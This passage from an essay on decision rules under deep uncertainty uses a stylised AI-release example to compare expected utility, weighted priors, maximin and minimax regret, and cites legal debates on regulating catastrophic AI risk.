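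Critics say the weights are as arbitrary as the single number they replace. Two ways of spreading the weight look neutral. One spreads it evenly over percentages, and the other spreads it evenly over orders of magnitude, so that the interval from 1 to 2 percent counts as much as the interval from 10 to 20 percent. The second method lowers the average from 38 to 17 percent. Testing remains the best choice here, but the method can change the decision in other cases. For a range of 30 to 90 percent, the even spread over percentages gives an average of 60 percent, which favours holding, while the spread over orders of magnitude gives about 55 percent, which favours testing. A company that could defend its weights could also defend the resulting average, so it would not be in deep uncertainty.

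This objection is correct about the exact weights, but the company may be able to decide without them. Suppose it averages only the two executives' estimates. Testing first has the highest expected utility if the 75 percent estimate gets between about 1.5 and 76 percent of the weight. If the executives agree that each estimate deserves at least a quarter of the weight, the averages run from 19.5 to 56.5 percent. Testing first is best under every prior in that range, so both worst-case rules recommend it. If they agree only on a minimum of a fifth, the averages run from about 16 to 60 percent, and the two rules still recommend different options.

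The range can also be criticised as arbitrary. Halpern and Leung point out that a set of priors draws a sharp line between what is possible and what is not, and they ask why anyone should be sure where that line lies. Under worst-case expected utility, a company that declines to assign weights still behaves exactly as if it were certain that p is 75 percent, its *least favourable prior*. Someone who finds equal weights arbitrary has no obvious reason to be more comfortable putting all the weight on the most alarming estimate.

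Ellsberg's urns illustrate the other objection, that the spread does matter. Nothing distinguishes black from red in urn B, so averaging over its possible contents gives each colour a chance of one half, the same as in urn A. A person who averages would therefore have no reason to prefer urn A. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, concede that it is debatable whether preferring urn A is rational, but maintain that many people would stand by that preference after reflection.

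A Bayesian can reply that a common preference may still be a mistake. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B has a one-half probability of winning, whatever the urn contains, so urn B need not be worse than urn A. This argument works for the urns but not for the release decision. The company cannot remove its uncertainty about the odds by randomizing, because holding with certainty is the only mixture of release now, test first and hold that has the same expected utility at every p.

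In Halpern and Leung's robot example, if each height of stairs has a probability of one half, checking the box has the highest expected utility, but by only one unit with 10,000 at stake. Raising the probability of either height to 51 percent makes it best to carry on or go back instead, depending on which height is more likely. Halpern and Leung argue that having no idea which height is right is very different from believing the two equally likely. A defender of averaging can note that when such a small change reverses the choice, little is lost by choosing wrongly. At 51 percent, checking falls only 99 short of the best option. But this is reassuring only if the right probability is close to one half, and the robot has no evidence that it is.

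Averaging therefore works for a person who is willing to state weights and stand by them. It helps a board or a government less if its members cannot agree on the weights, because different weights produce different averages and the group still has a range, now of averages instead of priors.

### Weighting the priors without averaging them

Some proposals take plausibility into account without reducing the set to one prior. Halpern and Leung give each prior a weight between 0 and 1, with a weight of 1 for the most plausible. They multiply the expected regret under each prior by its weight and choose the policy for which the largest product is smallest:

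weighted regret of c = max_P [weight of P × expected regret of c under P].

If every prior has weight 1, this rule is worst-case expected regret. It becomes expected utility if the weights of all priors but one shrink to 0. The weights can change as evidence arrives, so a company that learns enough about its system moves from worst-case expected regret towards expected utility.

Suppose the company considers only two priors, 1 percent and 75 percent. If the 75 percent prior is more plausible and has a weight of 1, the weighted regret of testing is 50. The weighted regret of holding is 99 times the weight of the 1 percent prior, as long as that product is above 25. So the company should hold if it considers the 1 percent prior at most about half as plausible as the 75 percent prior. It should release now only if the weight of the 75 percent prior is below about 3 percent of the weight of the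 1 percent prior.

These weights are not probabilities, and treating them as probabilities can change the decision. If the company gives the 1 percent prior a weight of 0.4 and the 75 percent prior a weight of 1, weighted regret is 39.6 for holding and 50 for testing, so it should hold. If it instead rescales the same weights to add up to 1 and uses them to average the priors, it gets a 54 percent chance of danger and should test.

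Halpern and Leung see an advantage in not requiring the weights to add up to 1. Each of infinitely many hypotheses can then be given a weight of 1, even when it is impossible to give them all the same positive probability. Giving every hypothesis a weight of 1 also avoids having to choose between spreading weight evenly over percentages and over orders of magnitude. But when the priors are not all equally plausible, somebody still has to judge how much they differ, and the executives could disagree about that too.

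The *smooth ambiguity model* of Klibanoff and colleagues starts from averaging and adds a dislike of uncertain odds. Their examples include a manager who asks several experts how likely a venture is to succeed, gets different numbers, and has some opinion about whom to trust. The manager may put a 20 percent chance on one expert being the best informed, but this is a much shakier 20 percent than the known odds of a lottery. To allow for this, the model passes each expected utility through a function φ before averaging:

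value of c = Σ μ(P) × φ(expected utility of c under P),

where μ(P) is the probability that P is the right prior. If φ is a straight line, the formula reduces to ordinary averaging and expected utility. If φ flattens out as utility rises, a bad result under one prior counts for more than an equally large good result under another, and the decision maker is averse to ambiguity. One convenient form is φ(x) = −e^(−αx)/α, in which a larger α means more aversion.

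Suppose the company gives the 1 and 75 percent priors equal probability. Testing has an expected utility of 78.6 under the 1 percent prior and −25 under the 75 percent prior. The table shows the guaranteed utility that would be as good as testing for several values of α.

| Ambiguity aversion | Certain equivalent of testing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| None (φ is a straight line) | 26.8 | Test first |
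| α = 0.01 | 13.9 | Test first |
| α = 0.03 | −3.4 | Hold |
| α without limit | −25 | Hold |

The switch comes at an α of about 0.025. Releasing now does much worse at every α. As α grows, the model approaches worst-case expected utility, which Klibanoff and colleagues describe as the extreme case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

One purpose of the smooth model is to separate what people believe from how cautious they are. With worst-case expected utility, a wide set of priors may reflect poor information, a cautious temperament or both. If a regulator insists on including 75 percent in the range, outsiders can't tell whether the regulator has evidence for that figure or wants a margin of safety. The smooth model represents beliefs with μ and caution with φ, so two people can share evidence and disagree openly about how careful to be. Hayashi acknowledges that the set of priors in the regret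 rule also combines beliefs and caution.

The drawback is that μ must be a single, precise probability distribution over the priors, so a company that found the Bayesian's weights arbitrary will find these no easier to defend. Economists have also disagreed about whether the model is coherent. Epstein (2010) presented new Ellsberg-style thought experiments as paradoxes for it. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a reply in the same journal, argues that the model handles them naturally and that they show its strengths over worst-case expected utility.

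Hayashi applies a similar idea to regret, but with one prior. Each regret is raised to a power before averaging. A power of 1 gives expected utility, and higher powers approach minimax regret. With a power in between, the choice that minimizes average regret can differ from the one that maximizes expected utility, even when everyone accepts the same probability. At a 75 percent chance of danger, holding has the higher expected utility and the lower expected regret. But if the company cubes its regrets first, holding scores 0.25 × 100³ = 250,000 and testing scores only 0.25 × 20³ + 0.75 × 60³ = 164,000, so the company should test.

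## Worst outcome or worst regret when no probabilities are used

If the company cannot rule out any value of p, the two worst-case rules become maximin, which ranks policies by their lowest utility, and minimax regret, which ranks them by their largest regret.

| Policy | Lowest utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | −1000 | 1000 |
| Test first | −60 | 60 |
| Hold | 0 | 100 |

Under maximin the company holds the system, and under minimax regret it tests first.

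### Savage's objection to Wald

The statistician Abraham Wald studied maximin in a 1950 book, as a rule for experimenters who have no prior or do not know it. He counted losses instead of utilities, so his version minimizes the maximum loss and is called "minimax". Leonard Savage reviewed the book a year later and proposed a different way to choose an action that works well in every state. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) identifies this proposal as the origin of minimax regret. Manski (2019) recounts in *Econometrics For Decision Making* that Savage called Wald's rule "ultrapessimistic". Savage objected that someone who follows it may keep acting as if completely ignorant, however much relevant evidence an experiment provides.

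The release example has this problem. If a test misses a fraction m of dangerous systems, testing a dangerous system has a utility of −1000m, which is below the 0 that holding guarantees. A company using maximin would therefore hold the system even if the test missed only one dangerous system in 10,000. Under minimax regret, the largest regret of testing is 20 or 1000m, whichever is greater, and the largest regret of holding is 100, so the company tests if the test misses fewer than 10 percent of dangerous systems. The test in the example misses 6 percent, so the company would use it.

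Manski describes the same contrast in medicine. When a randomized trial compares two treatments, a doctor using maximin ignores the results. In a trial with groups of equal size, minimax regret comes close to choosing the treatment with the better average result. But minimax regret can also waste evidence. *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015) notes that Giovanni Parmigiani criticized it for this in 1992. Joerg Stoye later found a case in which a doctor using minimax regret ignores a trial completely. The patients differ in some continuously measured trait, and the doctor assumes nothing about how the response to treatment varies with it. The results then give the doctor no information about a patient whose trait differs even slightly from those of the patients in the trial. Someone who refuses to assume that a new AI system resembles any earlier one is in a similar position.

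Maximin can also fail to choose between very different options. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, describe a firm that must set a price without knowing what its rival will charge. The product costs 1 to make, the only customer will pay up to 4, and prices are whole numbers. At any price from 1 to 4, the firm's worst result is zero profit because the rival may undercut it, so all four prices are equally good under maximin. Minimax regret selects 3. The possibility that the rival charges almost nothing does not affect this choice, because the firm then cannot make a profit at any price.

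### A disaster that the company cannot prevent

Suppose the company adds a third state to its table, in which a rival releases an unsafe system whatever the company does. The resulting disaster is slightly worse than the one the company's own system could cause. The company's policy makes only a small difference to the outcome in this state, perhaps because an early release brings people some benefits before the disaster.

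| Utility | System is safe | System is dangerous | Rival causes disaster | Lowest utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −1000 | −1010 | −1010 | 1000 |
| Test first | 80 | −60 | −1020 | −1020 | 60 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | −1030 | −1030 | 100 |

Maximin now favours releasing at once. Holding the system had protected the company from a possible loss of 1000, and the company gives up that protection to do 20 units better in a state where disaster strikes anyway. The regrets in the new column are only 0, 10 and 20, so the largest regrets for the options are still 1000, 60 and 100, and minimax regret still recommends testing.

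The choice maximin favours also depends on how bad the two disasters are relative to each other. If the rival's disaster were 40 units milder, the values in the new column would be −970, −980 and −990. The worst outcome of releasing now would again be the company's own disaster, at −1000, and maximin would favour testing first, while the regrets would not change. Those 40 units are only about 4 percent of the harm, and nobody can measure the harm of civilization ending that precisely.

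People who want to move fast in AI often argue that if they don't build a system, a less careful rival will. When probabilities are used, the strength of this argument depends on how likely that is. Suppose the company's own system has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, given that the rival does not cause a disaster. Releasing now then has the highest expected utility only if the probability of the rival's disaster is above about 74 percent. If the 5 percent chance is instead 50 percent, the threshold rises to about 98 percent. Under maximin, the argument succeeds as long as the company cannot rule out the rival's disaster.

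This result makes it harder to regard maximin as the cautious rule. Two companies that both follow it may both release untested systems if neither can rule out that the other will be reckless. Together they could cause the disaster that each had treated as beyond its control. A company that expects its own release to provoke its rival's should count that among the consequences of releasing, as in models of racing and pacing, instead of treating the rival's behaviour as fixed.

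The race argument fails under minimax regret only if the disaster is unavoidable. Suppose instead that the rival's system will cause a disaster unless the company releases a safe one first. In that state, releasing now has a utility of 100, and testing or holding has a utility of −1000. The regret of testing or holding is therefore 1100, which exceeds the regret of 1000 that the company risks by releasing a dangerous system. If the company considers that state possible, minimax regret also recommends releasing now.

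One argument for disregarding a disaster that no policy would prevent is that a decision should depend on what the decision maker can change. Puppe and Schlag state a version of this as an axiom, which they trace to work by Herman Chernoff in 1954. Suppose there is a one-half chance that the company's policy will not take effect and the company will instead get a result that depends only on the state. The axiom requires the company to rank its policies as it would without that risk. Minimax regret satisfies the axiom because the risk halves every regret. Maximin violates it in the original two-state example, where it switches from holding to testing if the imposed result is −400 when the system is safe and 0 when it is dangerous.

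A defender of maximin may have an answer. The mathematician John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) examined which axioms rules of this kind satisfy, and in 1954 he published axioms that single out maximin. Puppe and Schlag show that these axioms don't require a decision-maker to focus on the worst state unless the ranges of possible utilities in different states overlap. Suppose utilities could range from −1000 to 100 in the first two states but could not exceed −1010 in the third. The company could then ignore the third state, apply maximin to the other two and hold the system without breaking any of the axioms.

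However, this defence fails if some conceivable policy, such as protection against the rival's system, would raise utility in the third state above −1000. The ranges would then overlap, and a company using maximin would again have to count the rival's disaster. The lack of overlap also weakens the case for minimax regret, because its axioms would equally allow the company to consider only the third state.

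Low regrets can also mislead. The third state is the worst in the table, but its largest regret is 20, so the rival hardly matters to the choice among these three policies. A company that looked only at regrets might conclude that the rival hardly matters at all, and overlook the value of finding a fourth policy, such as an agreement with the rival, which could be worth about 1000 units in that state. The company needs the original utilities to see this. A disaster that is unavoidable under the listed policies may be avoidable under another, and adding a policy to the list can change the regrets of all the others.

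### Lawyers on worst cases

Legal scholars have argued about maximin mainly as a guide to regulation. Tokson, who favours it for AI, describes a widely held view that precaution can be justified when a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and nobody can quantify its costs and benefits. He concludes that AI needs meaningful regulation now, and rejects both leaving companies alone and a flexible wait-and-see approach. He considers California's SB 1047 a small step in the right direction. The bill, which the governor vetoed, would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models.

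Maximin supports a stricter policy than the basic safety requirements Tokson cites, which resemble "test first" more than "hold". It favours testing, whose worst outcome is −60, over releasing now, whose worst outcome is −1000, but it recommends a ban if one is a realistic option. Tokson also accepts that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers estimated that the benefits it impedes outweigh the harms. That qualification is sensible, but it requires weighing benefits against harms, which maximin does not do.

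The rival state is a further problem for the legal argument, because one country's rules do not bind developers elsewhere. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) call for precautionary regulation of AI as a technology, with options for international regulation. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to act. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay may have irreversible consequences. They also write that competition between the United States and China has intensified a race between laboratories. If states accepted and enforced such a duty, the rival's disaster would become avoidable. Until they do, a government that reasons by maximin has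 the same incentive to race as the company in the example.

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who has written about maximin for years, is more doubtful. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he starts from the conditions under which the philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made sense. The chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and has other options whose outcomes could be hard to accept. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner that fits these conditions fairly well, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without probabilities, it would be foolhardy to risk being shot for an extra $50.

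Sunstein objects that real regulation seldom looks like this, because precautions have their own costs and risks. Eliminating the worst case for AI would also give up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He asks regulators to consider best cases too, since some technologies may bring "miracles". He also imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on preventing one of them and have nothing left to address an extremely bad, but not catastrophic, hazard with a 90 percent chance of occurring.

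Sunstein does reject economists' standard criticism that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite aversion to risk. He replies that this assumes the chooser has probabilities, and under Knight's uncertainty there are none. Inferring probabilities from people's choices doesn't show that they know the odds, he argues, because one can also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers.

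Instead of a fixed rule, Sunstein suggests asking how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's, and how much the safer option gives up. In the original example, testing has a worst case 940 units better than releasing now and gives up 20 in the best case, so the company should not release at once. Holding improves the worst case by only another 60 and gives up 80, so testing could still be a reasonable choice under his approach. His conclusion is closer to Tokson's than his objections might suggest. Where the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he supports strong protective measures, including for AI, and accepts that some may turn out to be excessive.

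Farber approaches the question from the side of government practice. American agencies analyse the costs and benefits of major rules under instructions known as Circular A-4. The 2003 version that he reviews tells them to present scenarios when they cannot estimate probabilities, but not how to construct the scenarios or what to do with the results. Farber calls maximin "a blunt tool", especially where precaution is expensive. Among the alternatives, he sees several advantages in a rule that gives each policy the score

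α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case,

where a higher α means more pessimism. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested such an average in 1951. Farber likes it because elected officials can understand it and have to state openly how pessimistic they are.

In the two-state example, the scores come from the expected-utility formulas with α in place of p, so the company tests when α is between 2.1 and 57 percent. People who could not agree on the probability of danger may well disagree about α for the same reasons.

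Farber suggests that the rule can express regret, both at disasters and at missed opportunities. But the rule compares best and worst cases that may belong to different states, whereas regret compares policies within one state. When the table includes the rival's disaster, releasing now has both the highest best case (100) and the highest worst case (−1010), so it scores highest at every α, even for a complete pessimist. Sunstein's two questions have the same weakness if a regulator applies them only to the extremes. The most important fact, that releasing a dangerous system is 940 worse than testing it, is in the middle column and affects neither extreme.

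Farber also describes Robust Decision Making, which covers more than the extremes. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the method, in which analysts run a computer model under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, find the conditions in which a plan fails, revise the plan and repeat. Analysts using it would at least notice the middle column, but would still need a standard for deciding which failures to accept.

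In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) doubts that general precautions would help much. She argues that regulation based on risk management cannot prevent harms nobody can foresee, that some harm is inevitable while society learns about new applications, and that rules should be specific to particular uses. Her argument is plausible for harms from which society can recover, but it offers little guidance on a disaster after which nobody could apply what was learned.

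### Mixing policies

A mixture of policies often has a lower maximum regret than any single policy. Suppose the only options are releasing now and holding, but the company can release the system to a share x of its users. If benefits and harms are both proportional to x, the regret is 100(1 − x) when the system is safe and 1000x when it is dangerous. The maximum regret is lowest when these are equal, at x = 1/11, where both are about 91, compared with 100 if the company holds the system back from everyone.

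The 1/11 share of users is numerically equal to the expected-utility threshold for p, the probability that the system is dangerous. With these two options, releasing has higher expected utility than holding when p is below 1/11. Both numbers equal the possible gain divided by the sum of the possible gain and the possible loss, 100 ÷ (100 + 1000).

*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski 2022) gives the general formula for choosing between two options when neither dominates the other. Minimax regret always leads to a mixture of the two. Maximizing expected utility never requires one, since a mixture cannot beat the better of its parts. Maximin leads to a mixture only in some cases, such as when each option yields 1 in the state where the other yields 0, so that an even split guarantees an average of one half.

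In medicine, a planner may make a large mistake by giving a new treatment to every patient or to none. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), Manski argues for mixing the two options by dividing the patients between treatments. Some patients will then certainly receive the worse treatment, but the division limits the size of either mistake. He compares this to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. Dividing the patients works because one patient's bad reaction does not harm those who received the other treatment.

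The same reasoning may suit an AI system whose worst fault is giving its users bad advice. It fails if a single released system can cause a catastrophe for everyone, because people who did not receive the system are then no safer than those who did.

| Policy, with only release now and hold on the list | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release to 1/11 of users, harm proportional | 91 | 91 |
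| Release to 1/11 of users, one release is enough for disaster | 91 | 1000 |
| A 1/11 chance of releasing to everyone | 91 on average | 91 on average |
| Hold | 100 | 0 |

In the second row, the company gives up most of the benefits and keeps all of the danger, so holding has the lower maximum regret. Cases in between may not be much better. Suppose a dangerous system has an independent one-half chance of causing the disaster in each of 11 regions. Releasing it in one region instead of all 11 lowers the chance of disaster from nearly 100 percent to 50 percent, not to the 9 percent that a proportional reduction would give, and the regret if the system is dangerous is still about 500. A limited release may be worthwhile for what the company learns from it, but that benefit is separate from diversification.

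When one release is enough for disaster, the company can reproduce the 1/11 result only by holding a lottery over whole policies. The mathematics is the same as for dividing patients, as Manski notes, but the lottery reduces only the average harm. If the company draws "release" and the system is dangerous, it loses the full 1000.

With all three policies on the list, the best lottery has a 5/7 chance of testing and a 2/7 chance of holding. Its average regret is about 42.9 whether the system is safe (5/7 × 20 + 2/7 × 100) or dangerous (5/7 × 60), compared with a largest regret of 60 when testing is certain. The lottery never selects "release now", but removing that benchmark from the list would lower the chance of testing to 4/7.

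This lottery also maximises expected utility under one particular prior. The lowest expected regret the company can achieve rises with p up to 4/7 and falls after that. An opponent who wanted to maximise the company's expected regret, knowing that the company would respond with its best policy, would therefore set p to 4/7, the least favourable prior. At that value, testing and holding both have an expected regret of about 42.9, and so does any lottery between them. Perfect information is worth most at this prior, but the prior is not an estimate of the danger, so a company can use the 5/7 lottery without believing that its system has a 57 percent chance of being dangerous.

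Anderson and Zachary show that, without lotteries, a minimax-regret choice may not be the best choice under any prior. In the release example, the minimax-regret choice is testing, which is best for many values of p.

The lottery would reduce the chance of releasing a dangerous system from 6 percent to about 4.3 percent, but the company would sometimes hold back a safe system purely by chance. A harder problem is that the company learns nothing about the danger from the draw, so if it redid the calculation after drawing "test", it would conclude that it should draw again. The lottery therefore lowers the largest regret only if the company commits in advance to accepting the result.

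## How the list of options and scenarios changes the regret choice

The company's best lottery gives "release now" zero probability, yet removing that option changes the probabilities of the other two. The main objection to minimax regret is that, even without lotteries, adding or removing an option that nobody would choose can change which of the others has the lowest maximum regret.

### A fourth option

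Suppose someone proposes a defensive programme in which the company withholds its system and spends money protecting the public against similar systems. The programme has a utility of −20 if the system is safe, because the money is wasted, and 50 if the system is dangerous, because the defences are useful.

| Policy | Utility if safe | Utility if dangerous | Largest regret, three options | Largest regret, four options |
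|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −1000 | 1000 | 1050 |
| Test first | 80 | −60 | 60 | 110 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Defensive programme | −20 | 50 | – | 120 |

Adding the programme changes the choice from testing to holding, even though the programme itself ranks third. It raises the best available result in the dangerous state from 0 to 50, which adds 50 to the regret of each original option in that state. Testing's largest regret rises because it occurs in that state, while holding's stays the same because it occurs in the safe state, where nothing has changed.

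Expected utility ranks the original three options as before, because none of their expected utilities depends on the programme. At a 5 percent chance of danger, testing still ranks first and the programme ranks last, at −16.5. If the chance is above about 48 percent, the company should adopt the programme, but adding it to the list never makes the company switch from one original option to another. Maximin still recommends holding.

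Economists call the missing property *independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the ranking of two options should not depend on what else is on the list.

Adding a reckless option can push the choice the other way. In the cupcake example of Halpern and Leung, checking the box gave the robot the lowest maximum regret. They then add an option that doubles the stakes of carrying on, with a utility of 20,000 if one cupcake is broken and −20,000 if ten are. The maximum regret is now 10,000 for carrying on, 14,999 for checking and 20,000 for the other two options, so the robot carries on without checking.

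### Steering the decision by proposing options

Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the sole best choice in at least one scenario, adding a suitable rival to the list can make that option the minimax-regret choice. The rival has to be extremely good in that scenario and extremely bad in the others. For "release now", the rival could be a scheme with a utility of 1100 if the system is safe and −1100 if it is dangerous, such as putting the system in charge of critical infrastructure at once. With this scheme added to the original list, the largest regret is 1000 for releasing now, 1020 for testing, and 1100 for both holding and the scheme, so releasing now becomes the minimax-regret choice.

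A developer that wanted an early release could therefore gain from publishing an extravagant plan that it never meant to carry out. Opponents of release could use the defensive programme in the same way. If they persuade the regulator to accept any benefit between 40 and 120 in the dangerous state, the choice moves from testing to holding. Removing an option can also change the choice. A budget office that cancelled the programme would move the choice back to testing without taking any position on release.

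This kind of manipulation fails if the added option is dominated, because such an option leaves every existing regret unchanged, as Gulko and Leung (2015) point out in *Maximin Safety*. Adding a dominated option can, however, change what people choose. In an experiment the paper describes, 36 percent of people offered either $6 or a good pen took the pen. When another group was also offered an unattractive pen, 46 percent took the good one. Under minimax regret, a new option can change the existing regrets only if it beats every other option in at least one state. Anyone trying to steer the decision therefore has to make a specific claim about what the new option would achieve in that state, and a regulator can check that claim.

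The operator of Britain's electricity network has used minimax regret every year to decide which reinforcement projects to start. Anderson and Zachary warn that when several firms submit the projects, they could game such a process. In one of their examples, a planner can approve any combination of three projects. The cost of a combination is the sum of its projects' costs, and a negative cost is a profit.

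| Cost | Project X | Project Y | Project Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scenario B | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| Scenario C | 1 | −2 | −2 |

When X, Y and Z are all available, minimax regret approves only Y. If Z's sponsor withdraws it, the rule approves both X and Y. So a firm with no hope of getting Z approved can still submit it to block a competitor's X. A public fund that chose AI safety projects this way would have the same weakness.

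The choice also depends on whether officials consider decisions separately or together. In another of Anderson and Zachary's examples, a project costs 3 more than doing nothing in one scenario and saves 4 in the other, so a planner using minimax regret approves it. But a planner considering two identical projects together approves only one, because the maximum regret is 8 for approving neither, 6 for approving both, and 4 for approving one. Two agencies that each ruled on one such safeguard would therefore adopt both, while a single agency ruling on the pair would adopt only one. Minimizing the maximum cost gives the same odd result here.

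Anderson and Zachary suggest a possible remedy, which is to measure each option's shortfall from the median option instead of the best one, since an exaggerated claim barely changes the median. In the release example, this rule chooses testing both before and after the programme joins the list, and would do so even if the programme's sponsors claimed a benefit of 5000. However, the median depends on how many options are listed, so duplicates can change the choice, which they cannot do under ordinary minimax regret. If the sponsors submit the same programme twice under different names, the median falls to 0 in the safe state and rises to 0 in the dangerous one, and the rule chooses holding.

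### Choices that no probability supports

Once the programme is on the list, minimax regret selects holding, which no expected-utility maximizer would choose at any value of p. Testing has a higher expected utility than holding whenever p is below 57 percent, and the programme does whenever p is above 29 percent.

Anderson and Zachary give a similar example with three scenarios.

| Cost | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Largest regret |
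|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option x | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Option y | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Option z | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The lowest cost in each scenario is 0, so the costs are also the regrets, and minimax regret picks x. Option x has a lower expected cost than z only if scenario A has a probability of at least three quarters, and a lower expected cost than y only if scenario B has a probability of at least one third. These conditions can't both hold, because the probabilities would add up to more than 1. The example counts against the common belief that minimax regret must come close to giving all scenarios equal probabilities because it treats them alike.

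The problem arises because the options cannot be mixed. Tossing a coin between y and z has an average cost of 2.5, 2.5 and 1 in the three scenarios, which is lower than the cost of x in every one. Likewise, a lottery with a one-third chance of testing and a two-thirds chance of the programme averages about 13 whether the system is safe or dangerous, while holding is worth 0. If the company will use lotteries, minimax regret drops holding and gives testing a 4/7 chance and the programme 3/7. This mixture is also optimal under a least favourable prior of the kind Lim and Park describe. A government that refuses to decide by lottery is left with the choice that is not optimal under any probability.

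Comparing the four policies two at a time leads to a third choice. When the company compares only the programme and testing, the programme's largest regret is 100 and testing's is 110, so the programme wins. The programme also beats holding and releasing now, while holding loses to both testing and the programme. So the company tests if it considers the original three policies, holds if it considers all four together, and adopts the programme if it compares them in pairs.

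Pairwise comparisons can even go round in a circle, as Anderson and Zachary show. Here is a simple case, with three invented security plans and three threats:

| Utility | Theft of the model | Misuse by customers | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Plan B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Plan C | 1 | 0 | 2 |

When comparing only two plans, minimax regret picks the one with the larger lead in any single scenario. Plan A beats B because it leads by 2 on theft and trails by only 1 in each of the other scenarios. For the same reason, B beats C and C beats A. If a committee compares two of the plans and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so the chair can choose the winner by setting the order.

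### A few scenarios decide

Minimax rules appeal to public bodies largely because they need no probabilities, but they do need a list of scenarios, and the answer usually depends on very few of them. Anderson and Zachary prove that when a planner chooses a single quantity on a continuous scale, such as how much capacity to build, two scenarios are enough to determine the minimax-regret choice, provided that each scenario's regret falls to a single low point and then rises as the quantity increases. Raising the chosen quantity would increase the regret in one of these two scenarios, and lowering it would increase the regret in the other. A planner who sets n quantities needs at most n + 1 scenarios. The same limit applies to minimizing the maximum cost.

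Anderson and Zachary's case study is a 2015 report on how much generating capacity Britain should secure for the winter of 2019–20. Each extra megawatt would cost £49,000, and each megawatt-hour of unmet demand counted as a loss of £17,000. The report used 5 main scenarios and 14 minor ones, such as a severe winter, and minimax regret gave an answer of 47.8 gigawatts. Anderson and Zachary got the same figure from only the two most extreme scenarios, one in each direction, both of them minor. Analysts could have rewritten the other 17, including all the main ones, without changing the answer, as long as none became more extreme than those two. In 2021, a government-appointed expert panel raised concern about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were.

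Suppose a regulator used minimax regret to decide how many months a developer must wait before releasing a model, and asked fifty experts for scenarios. The chosen wait would typically depend on two of the scenarios, one in which delay causes large losses and one in which an early release is very harmful. The experts would probably have the least evidence about those two.

When there are only a few separate policies, adding one scenario can change the minimax-regret choice. If we keep the original three policies but add a state in which the system is dangerous in a way the test never detects, testing in that state ends in the same disaster as releasing now, with a utility of −1000. The largest regret for testing rises from 60 to 1000, while the largest regret for holding stays at 100, so holding becomes the choice. For an expected-utility maximizer, the choice depends on how likely the new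 state is. If detectable danger has a probability of 5 percent, testing remains the best policy until the probability of undetectable danger reaches about 6.8 percent.

An advocate of release could add a scenario in response, in which the system is safe and brings a medical breakthrough worth 1500 if the company releases it now, 1200 if it tests first and nothing if it holds. The largest regret is then 1500 for holding and 1000 for each of releasing now and testing first, so the rule again excludes holding. The company's two original states no longer affect the result.

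Published AI scenarios are a risky basis for a minimax regret analysis. If a regulator used the two endings of *AI 2027* as its states, whoever wrote those endings would in effect determine its decision. Carpenter and colleagues want one team to write disaster scenarios and a separate team of underwriters to price them. Minimax regret would use the first team's scenarios but ignore the underwriters' judgments of likelihood.

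Sometimes the minimax regret choice depends on every scenario in the list. Anderson and Zachary construct a case with three projects and five scenarios in which the minimax regret choice is to approve none of the projects. Leaving out any one scenario changes that choice, and each omission leads to a different set of approved projects.

In the published version of their paper, Anderson and Zachary recommend giving the list more structure, which they argue can make the result depend less on a handful of extreme scenarios. Planners might agree on some core scenarios, attach more extreme variants to each, and state only that a variant is less likely than its core. The rule then compares options by their worst-case expected regret, taken over all the probabilities that fit those statements. In the release example, testing would become the regret choice again if the participants agreed that undetectable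 danger is at most one twenty-fifth as likely as detectable danger. The worst expected regret of testing would then be about 96, just below the 100 for holding. Agreeing only that undetectable danger is less likely would not be enough. The participants would not have to agree on how likely either kind of danger is, but they would have to make some judgment about probability, which the original rule was meant to avoid.

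### What each rule keeps and gives up

Decision theorists compare rules by the conditions, or *axioms*, they satisfy. Savage, who had proposed minimax regret in 1951, published axioms in 1954 under which a person must choose as if maximizing expected utility with some set of probabilities. One axiom, the sure-thing principle, requires that the ranking of two policies not depend on states in which they give the same result. Minimax regret violates this principle. Testing is much better than releasing now if the danger is detectable, but the two policies tie under minimax regret once we add the undetectable danger, where both are worth −1000.

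Milnor compared several rules that work without probabilities. One of his conditions is that adding the same amount to every policy's utility in one state should not change the ranking. Expected utility and minimax regret satisfy this condition, so the cost of the hydrogen network did not change either ranking. Maximin violates it, as the insurance contract that pays 100 if the system is dangerous shows. The contract raises the lowest utility of testing to 40, above the 0 for holding, so maximin switches to testing.

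| Condition | Expected utility | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding any option leaves the ranking of the others unchanged | Keeps | Keeps | Gives up |
| Adding an option that is never the sole best in any state leaves it unchanged | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Adding a constant to every policy in one state leaves it unchanged | Keeps | Gives up | Keeps |
| States in which two policies do equally well do not affect their ranking | Keeps | Gives up | Gives up |
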